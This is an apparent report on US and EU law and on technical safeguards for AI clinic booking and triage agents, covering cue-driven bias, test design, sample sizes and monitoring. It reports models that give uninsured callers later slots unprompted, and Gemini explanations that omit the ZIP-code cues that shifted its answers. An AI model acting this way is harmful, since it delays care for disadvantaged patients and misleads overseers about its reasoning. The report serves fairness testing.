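Scheduling that uses race to shorten the longer-waiting group's wait carries more legal risk than before. As of June 2026, HHS's regulation let providers take affirmative action to overcome conditions that had limited participation by people of a particular race. The Department of Justice removed a similar clause from its own regulation in December 2025. HHS's 2024 rule allows tools that address health disparities only if their use isn't discriminatory. The method that protects whichever individuals would wait longest avoids this risk because it doesn't use race, but it reduced the gap in waiting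 times less.

Providers may also lose a source of information about their AI tools. Certified health software developers must currently disclose details of their AI tools in "model cards". According to Fenwick's *HHS’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, HHS proposed dropping this requirement in December 2025 and planned to finalise the change in August 2026.

### Medicaid's limits on waiting

Most people with Medicaid belong to a private plan that a state pays to arrange their care. Federal regulations (42 CFR 438.206) require these plans and the doctors in their networks to meet the state's standards for timely access, which must account for how urgently patients need care. Doctors must also offer Medicaid members opening hours at least as long as those they offer commercially insured patients. A clinic that saw new Medicaid patients only on Thursday afternoons could be in breach, although it might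 argue that its opening hours are the same for all patients and that it limits only the appointments available.

A 2024 rule added maximum waits for routine appointments: 15 business days for primary care and for obstetrics and gynecology, and 10 for outpatient mental health and addiction treatment. As published, these limits apply to contract periods beginning on or after July 9, 2027. Plans must meet them at least 90% of the time, and independent callers posing as patients will check compliance a year later.

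These standards limit how long members wait, but they allow members to wait longer than other patients. A plan would meet them even if a primary care agent offered every Medicaid member a visit in 14 business days and every privately insured patient a visit in two business days. The rules for plans also don't protect uninsured people, and they would cover the orthopedic clinic in the earlier example only if its state chose orthopedics as an additional specialty.

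### California's disclosure law and the EU's triage category

Under California's AB 3030, a clinic that uses generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical information must tell them that AI produced the message and how to reach a person. On a phone call, the notice must come at the start and again at the end. The clinic doesn't have to give this notice if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message.

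The law defines clinical information as information about a patient's health status and explicitly excludes appointment scheduling and billing. An agent that offers an appointment slot therefore need not disclose under this law that it is AI, but one that asks about a swollen calf and advises the caller to see a doctor today probably must. Since a caller may mention a symptom at any point, the simplest solution is to give the notice on every call.

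The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their intended purpose. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and software that ranks emergency calls. Developers of these systems must manage risks, examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, delayed them until December 2, 2027.

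Ordinary appointment scheduling isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A symptom checker that directs people to an emergency room is harder to classify, because the Act doesn't define emergency triage and a vendor can describe its product as general health information. If the product also counts as a medical device, it may be high-risk for that reason, with duties that apply from August 2028.

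### Later slots on the clinic's instruction

If an American clinic that takes Medicare tells its booking agent to make uninsured callers wait at least three weeks for a routine visit, none of the federal rules above clearly forbids it. The callers are not in an emergency department or a Medicaid plan, and Section 1557 doesn't protect insurance status. This conclusion is based on a reading of the legal texts, not on court rulings about such agents.

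The instruction would still delay Hispanic patients about 2.6 times as often as White patients, based on CDC figures for adults under 65. After the July change, that gap alone is unlikely to lead to federal action. But the instruction would be intentional discrimination if an email showed that a manager had proposed it to keep Hispanic patients away.

Some clinics have less freedom. Community health centres that accept federal grants must not deny care because a patient can't pay, and a wait long enough to amount to a refusal could breach that condition. State law may also be stricter. If the agent applies the three-week rule to a caller with a possible blood clot, the clinic risks a malpractice claim whatever insurance she has.

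### Later slots that nobody asked for

In the second case, the clinic's instructions do not mention insurance, but the model still gives uninsured callers later dates. If the model reacts only to insurance, federal discrimination law restricts this as little as it restricts the clinic's deliberate rule. But the clinic would find the delay harder to defend to its patients, because nobody decided that it was necessary.

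The legal position changes if rerunning the calls shows that the word "Hispanic" also moves the appointment. The model is then treating patients differently by ethnicity, not just applying a neutral rule that has uneven effects. The clinic could argue that it never intended this, so the patient can show only an uneven effect. The patient could reply that the clinic chose to use a system that treats ethnicity as a criterion. The legal texts don't settle who would win, but a clinic that learns of the shift and keeps the agent running will find it harder to claim that it didn't intend the different treatment.

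If the agent judges how urgent a complaint is, section 92.210 requires the clinic to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination, whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. The clinic has no such duty if the agent only fills appointment slots, so a patient must rely on the general ban on discrimination. Unintended discrimination is therefore hardest to challenge when the agent's work is purely administrative.

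### More referrals to the emergency room

Sending uninsured callers to the emergency room more often does not breach EMTALA. The advice is workable partly because the law requires the hospital to examine them when they arrive, which also supports the assumption about access that may explain the models' referrals. But the law does not make the visit free, and an uninsured patient who follows the advice may receive the whole bill. A Medicaid plan, by contrast, generally can't refuse to pay when its own representative told a member to seek emergency care.

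Choosing between an emergency room and a clinic is a clinical decision, so section 92.210 applies to the agent. But insurance is not a protected characteristic, and the provider breaks no federal discrimination rule by letting it affect where the patient is sent. In California, the agent would have to disclose that it is AI. In the EU, a system intended for this purpose could count as high-risk.

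If race causes the extra referrals, the additional care they lead to is not an obvious defence. HHS's Title VI regulation, in the June 2026 text, forbids a service that is "different, or is provided in a different manner" because of race, even if it is no worse. GPT-4o-mini's more urgent ratings for Black patients could therefore raise the same legal problem as less urgent ones. A provider could argue that nobody was harmed, but patients sent to an emergency room unnecessarily would have bills and lost hours as evidence of harm, and patients of other races with the same symptoms could complain that they were sent too late.

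## How a clinic can limit and test for the effect

Federal rules require a clinic to make reasonable efforts against discrimination but let it choose its own safeguards. The simplest is to withhold the patient's insurance and address from the model until it has rated how urgent the case is. A booking agent needs the insurance only to find a doctor and a slot, which it should do after the urgency is set.

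### Urgency first, insurance second

With this safeguard, the call from the woman with the sore knee and swollen calf would run in a different order. Ordinary software checks her identity and passes the model only the result, so her ZIP code never enters the prompt. The agent asks about her symptoms. A separate model call, which receives the symptoms, her age and her sex, returns a deadline such as "nurse today" or "visit within 14 days", and the software saves it. The booking agent receives her Medicaid status and her record of two missed visits only after the deadline is saved. It can offer any slot before the deadline, and if no doctor who takes Medicaid has a slot by then, the call goes to staff. The deadline can move earlier if she reports a new symptom, but the booking step can't make it later.

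Separating the two steps also makes errors easier to trace. If the deadline is wrong, the error is in the triage step, and if the deadline is right but the appointment falls after it, the error is in the booking step. But the agent could still treat patients with the same 14-day deadline differently, offering privately insured patients a slot on day 2 and Medicaid patients one on day 13. To prevent that, the scheduling software, not the model, should choose which slots to offer, starting with the earliest.

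The experiments on triage models don't test this whole sequence. The nearest evidence comes from *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), which asked five models for ESI levels on 9,346 pairs of cases built from MIMIC-IV-ED records. Within each pair, only the patient's sex and first name differed. The study compared an ordinary prompt with one that told the model to ignore demographics and one that left out name, age and sex.

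In the table below, each percentage is the share of pairs in which the two versions got different urgency levels. The number in brackets is the net gap in percentage points, calculated from the published ratios. It is positive when the woman got the less urgent level more often.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Instruction to ignore demographics | Name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% (+1.7) | 11.7% (+0.6) | 0.5% (0.0) |
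| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% (+4.4) | 11.3% (+4.1) | 11.9% (0.0) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% (+0.5) | 38.1% (−4.2) | 4.8% (0.0) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% (−0.5) | 34.3% (+0.8) | 13.5% (−0.5) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% (−1.8) | 48.9% (−1.0) | 63.5% (−0.3) |

Removing names, ages and gendered words eliminated DeepSeek's 4.4-point disadvantage for women, but 11.9% of its pairs still got different levels. The two texts in a pair should be almost identical without those details, so most of the remaining differences are probably random. Young and Matthews measured random variation directly only for Gemini, which changed 0.4% of its answers when they submitted the same prompt twice. If the differences in 63.5% of Nemotron's pairs are also random, the model is too inconsistent for triage, whether or not it treats men and women equally.

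Nemotron matched the nurse's level less often when the prompt left out the personal details (26.7% of cases, compared with 35.2% for the ordinary prompt), probably in part because age matters in triage. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (Lee et al., 2025) adds that some illnesses cause different symptoms in men and women. A clinic therefore has good reason to withhold the payer and the address but keep age and sex.

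### Cues that survive deletion

Patients volunteer cues about their circumstances in their own words. If a patient writes "I've put this off for three weeks because I lost my coverage", a filter that deletes the sentence to remove the insurance cue also deletes the clinical fact that the patient waited three weeks. Other cues, such as the name of a free clinic or a mention of night shifts, are harder to find.

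American prosecutors face the same problem with race-blind charging, in which software removes race-related details from the police report before they decide on charges. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) describes the trade-off between keeping useful information and removing clues to race, and recommends measuring how well a reader can still guess the person's race. A clinic can run the same test for insurance by giving a model the redacted intake notes and having it guess each patient's payer. If the guesses are no more accurate than always naming the most common payer, that model finds few usable clues in the text.

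Instead of deleting details about a patient's circumstances, a clinic could rewrite the patient's account in clinical language. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in the voices of a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient shaped by family and tradition. Twelve open models answered 63.5% of the questions correctly in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the financial-strain voice and 53.1% in the family-and-tradition voice. In one case, the clinical version said "no hallucinations", while the patient said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". With the patient's wording, eight of 11 models chose a form of dementia known for visual hallucinations.

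The gap fell from 9.8 to 4.7 points when the same model first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical summary, leaving out money, work and family pressure, and then answered from the summary alone. Accuracy on the patients' accounts rose by 3.9 points. Having the model fill in a fixed form instead narrowed the gap by about as much, but accuracy was 7.1 points lower than with the prose summary.

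These were exam questions, not triage decisions. The patient accounts were also more than twice as long as the clinical ones, so length may explain part of the gap. Singh and colleagues warn that the rewriting step sometimes invents plausible details, so a clinic that uses it should keep the patient's original words and check the summary against them, especially for danger signs.

### Social facts that a safe plan needs

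A strict filter removes some information that is necessary for safe care. A nurse can't call back a patient who has no phone. A patient without transport may need an ambulance or a home visit, and someone who sleeps outdoors can't rest a leg or keep a wound clean.

After setting the urgency level, the agent can ask every patient about these needs: "Can you get here today?", "What number can we reach you on tonight?", "Is there somewhere you can rest, and someone who can stay with you?" The answers can change where the patient gets care or prompt the clinic to arrange a ride, but they can't make the case less urgent. Asking also keeps the agent from guessing based on a label like "uninsured", since many uninsured people have a car and some insured people don't.

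This arrangement fails when a social fact is also a clinical one. For example, a man with a fever who spent the night outside in January may have a dangerously low body temperature by the time he arrives. Triage has to account for the cold, so the agent should ask about exposure to heat and cold as a symptom question.

### Fixed rules for danger signs

For the most dangerous symptoms, a clinic can use ordinary code instead of the model to decide where to send callers. The agent asks every caller the same short list of questions, such as whether one leg is more swollen than the other. The code then sends anyone who answers yes to a nurse or an emergency line, whatever their insurance.

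Models also need such a backstop for reasons unrelated to bias. Nurses had put 16.8% of the patients in Young and Matthews' sample at level 1, but Gemini put only 1.6% there. It rated 78% of the nurses' level 1 patients as level 2.

Rules cover only the signs on the list, and an unclear answer such as "it's always like that" still has to be interpreted. The clinic can treat every unclear answer as a yes, which sends more calls to nurses, and should measure whether callers with some accents then wait for a nurse more often.

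### Telling the model to ignore the cue

Instructing the model is the easiest safeguard to add, but its effects are the least predictable. In the experiment on income and ZIP codes, Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, found that an instruction reduced the spread between stated cues from 50 points to 17 in Gemini and from 37 to 0 in Claude. But it widened Gemini's gap for one of the six pairs of ZIP codes. The instruction also told the models to judge urgency by the worst plausible cause. This could close a gap by sending almost everyone to the emergency room, and Wong doesn't report the resulting referral rates.

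Other studies found weaker results. In tests by Aljohani and colleagues, most models reacted to insurance and housing despite such an instruction. In the study by Singh and colleagues, telling models to disregard the patient's voice narrowed the gap by 14%, mainly by lowering accuracy on the clinical version. *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (2026) tested two small Qwen models on 300 cases and found that prompts warning of bias did not improve accuracy.

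Telling a model to ignore demographics can also create a gap. GPT-4.1-Nano treated men and women almost equally with the ordinary prompt, but with this instruction added, men got the less urgent level 4.2 percentage points more often than women. Across 9,346 pairs, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably reduce the effect. It reduced gaps in the study by Lee and colleagues, but Young and Matthews found that it lowered agreement with nurses in all five models and increased the share of pairs with differing answers in four.

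### Training the effect out

Fine-tuning made Aljohani and colleagues' small Qwen model much steadier, but it needed a large set of nurses' decisions, and a model can copy the biases in those decisions. Some of the effect also remained. After fine-tuning, a line about a well-off neighbourhood still made 5.11% of answers less urgent, compared with 1.14% for a line about a deprived one.

EquityGuard, a method by Ji, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models*, penalises a model during training for reacting to cues. Each training example has three versions: a neutral text, the same text with one cue (such as "African-American"), and the same text with a further cue (such as "low-income background"). A model represents each text internally as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the distance d between two embeddings measures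 how differently it represents them. EquityGuard adds this penalty, multiplied by 0.1, to the usual penalty for wrong answers:

penalty = max(0, 1 + d(neutral, one cue) − d(neutral, two cues))

If the one-cue version is 0.2 from the neutral version and the two-cue version is 0.9 from it, the penalty is 1 + 0.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. Training lowers the penalty by moving the one-cue version closer to the neutral one, but it can also do so by moving the two-cue version further away. That is a strange goal for a fairness method, because the second cue doesn't change the medical question either. In the published examples, training pulls versions with race and sex cues towards the neutral text, while low income, homelessness and illiteracy appear only in the versions it pushes away.

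The preprint's results fit that pattern. The team trained two open models, LLaMA3 8B and Mistral v0.3, to match patients to clinical trials and answer medical questions, but did not test triage. The table shows how well the models ranked trials, with 100% being a perfect order.

| Model and patient group | Without EquityGuard | With EquityGuard |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, range across seven racial groups | 67.7–72.6% | 70.1–70.6% |
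| LLaMA3, low income | 81.3% | 89.8% |
| LLaMA3, disabled | 79.1% | 59.9% |
| Mistral, low income | 73.4% | 56.7% |
| Mistral, homeless | 65.4% | 68.8% |

The method made performance almost equal across racial groups but not across social groups. Ji and colleagues describe performance across the social groups as more consistent, yet the gap between LLaMA3's best and worst results among the six social groups grew from 26.0 to 29.9 points. The method worked better on medical questions, where LLaMA3's error rate for low-income patients fell from 18.4% to 12.7%. A clinic can't change the internals of a commercial model, so the vendor would have to apply the method. Both would still need to test the result on triage.

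### A test a clinic can run

Because the same safeguard helped one model and harmed another, the clinic has to test the agent it will use, with the clinic's own instructions and a copy of its calendar. The clinic must reset the test calendar to the same free slots after every run, or earlier bookings will change which slots later test patients can get.

Each case needs several versions:

| Version | Example of the added line | Purpose |
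|---|---|---|
| Control | None | Gives the agent's answer without a cue |
| Neutral filler | "Form completed at the front desk." | Shows the effect of adding any text |
| Stated cue, favourable | "Has private insurance through her employer." | One side of the main comparison |
| Stated cue, unfavourable | "Has no health insurance." | The other side |
| Implied cues | A ZIP code from a richer or a poorer area | Tests inference from address |
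| Patient's own words | "I'm between jobs, so money's tight." | Tests what a filter may miss |
| Positive control | "One calf has been swollen since yesterday." | Must make the answer more urgent |

Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested 32 personal details, each in a positive and a negative form. Models tended to change their severity ratings when certain words appeared, whether the detail was positive or negative, so the clinic's test needs opposite cues. The clinic should use several pairs of ZIP codes, because Gemini's gap in Wong's test ranged from 7.3 points in Chicago to 16.0 in New York.

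The cases should come from the clinic's own mix of complaints, and a short pilot can remove those that get the same recommendation every time. Wong tried an abdominal case that always produced an emergency referral, so it could not show whether a cue made a difference. A useful case gets the urgent answer in perhaps 20 to 80% of control runs. The test should also include a few clear emergencies, in a separate group, because a single cue that downgrades one of them matters more than an average. Results from borderline cases will overstate how many real patients a cue affects, so the clinic should weight them by how common such cases are.

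To test an agent that asks questions, a clinic can have a second program play the patient from a script, revealing each symptom only when asked. The clinic then records the agent's questions, the urgency level and destination it chose, any transfer to staff, and every slot it offered. The agent's explanations are a poor substitute for this record. In Wong's test, ZIP codes shifted Gemini's recommendations, but its explanations never mentioned them. The clinic should also review the agent's text separately, because *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model can add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or reliability without changing its final answer. Staff who receive the agent's summary would read those assumptions.

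Clinics can build on published work. Wong released the code, prompts and raw results, and Young and Matthews released their code. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (2024) covers language models in health more broadly. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, by Kim, Hasan and colleagues (2024), offers a framework for healthcare organisations rather than a test of one model. Its co-authors include Sara Murray, who helped lead UCSF's no-show project.

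### How many runs

The number of runs depends on the smallest gap the clinic wants to find. Suppose that the agent sends 75% of uninsured patients and 70% of privately insured patients to urgent care. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding a gap of that size), the number of runs per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

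The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the significance level and the power. With p₁ = 0.75 and p₂ = 0.70, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.21) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,250.

| Rates compared | Gap | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 73% | 2 points | About 7,500 |
| 75% and 70% | 5 points | About 1,250 |
| 75% and 65% | 10 points | About 325 |
| 75% and 55% | 20 points | About 85 |
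| 75% and 42% | 33 points | About 30 |

With 30 runs per version, as in several of the headache experiments, a test would detect a real 5-point gap only about 7% of the time, so a result of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that no gap exists. The clinic should decide beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate, then check whether the uncertainty range excludes anything larger. If 1,250 runs of each version show a 1-point gap, the true gap could be from 2.5 points in one direction to 4.5 in the other. That range would satisfy a clinic with a 5-point limit but not one with a 2-point limit.

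Running one headache case 1,250 times satisfies the formula, but it measures the gap only for that headache, to within about 3.5 points. Suppose the true gap varies between complaints with a standard deviation of 10 points. That one case would then estimate the clinic's average gap only to within about 20 points. Running 250 cases five times each would take the same number of runs but shrink the margin to about 4 points, and the clinic could still use the five runs of each case to measure random variation.

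Comparing paired versions of the same case can reduce the work, because the versions share the same symptoms. If the model answers each version once and its answers differ in 15% of pairs, about 470 cases are enough to detect a 5-percentage-point gap between versions.

### After launch

Once the agent is taking real calls, the clinic should compare groups by payer, race and language. For each group, it should measure the days until the first slot offered, time in the waiting room, the share of callers transferred to staff, and how long those callers then waited. These comparisons also show gaps caused by the clinic's own scheduling rules or no-show predictor.

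A comparison of waiting times by insurance has to account for why people called. In an invented example, every injured patient waits 3 days and every patient with long-standing pain waits 12, whatever their insurance. If 300 of 500 privately insured callers have injuries but only 200 of 500 Medicaid callers do, and the rest have long-standing pain, the average waits are 6.6 and 8.4 days. The 1.8-day gap comes entirely from the mix of complaints. The clinic should adjust for the complaint the patient reported, not the urgency level the agent assigned. If the agent wrongly rates Medicaid callers as less urgent, comparing patients with the same assigned level would hide the error.

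A small clinic with 50 uninsured callers a week would have to monitor calls for about half a year to reach the 1,250 callers needed to find a 5-point gap. A scripted test can produce as many calls in a day or so, but it leaves out the accents, interruptions and years of old notes that come with real calls, so the clinic needs both monitoring and scripted tests. It should also compare, across payers, how many patients given a routine slot went to an emergency room before their visit, because that can reveal a danger sign the agent missed.

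The clinic should repeat the scripted test after every change of model, standing instructions or booking rules, using the same cases so the results are comparable. An instruction that eliminated Claude's gap only narrowed Gemini's, so a safeguard that worked with the old model may fail with the new one. The contract should require the vendor to announce updates in advance and keep the previous version available, so that if the new version fails the test, the clinic can go back to the old one while the vendor looks for the cause.
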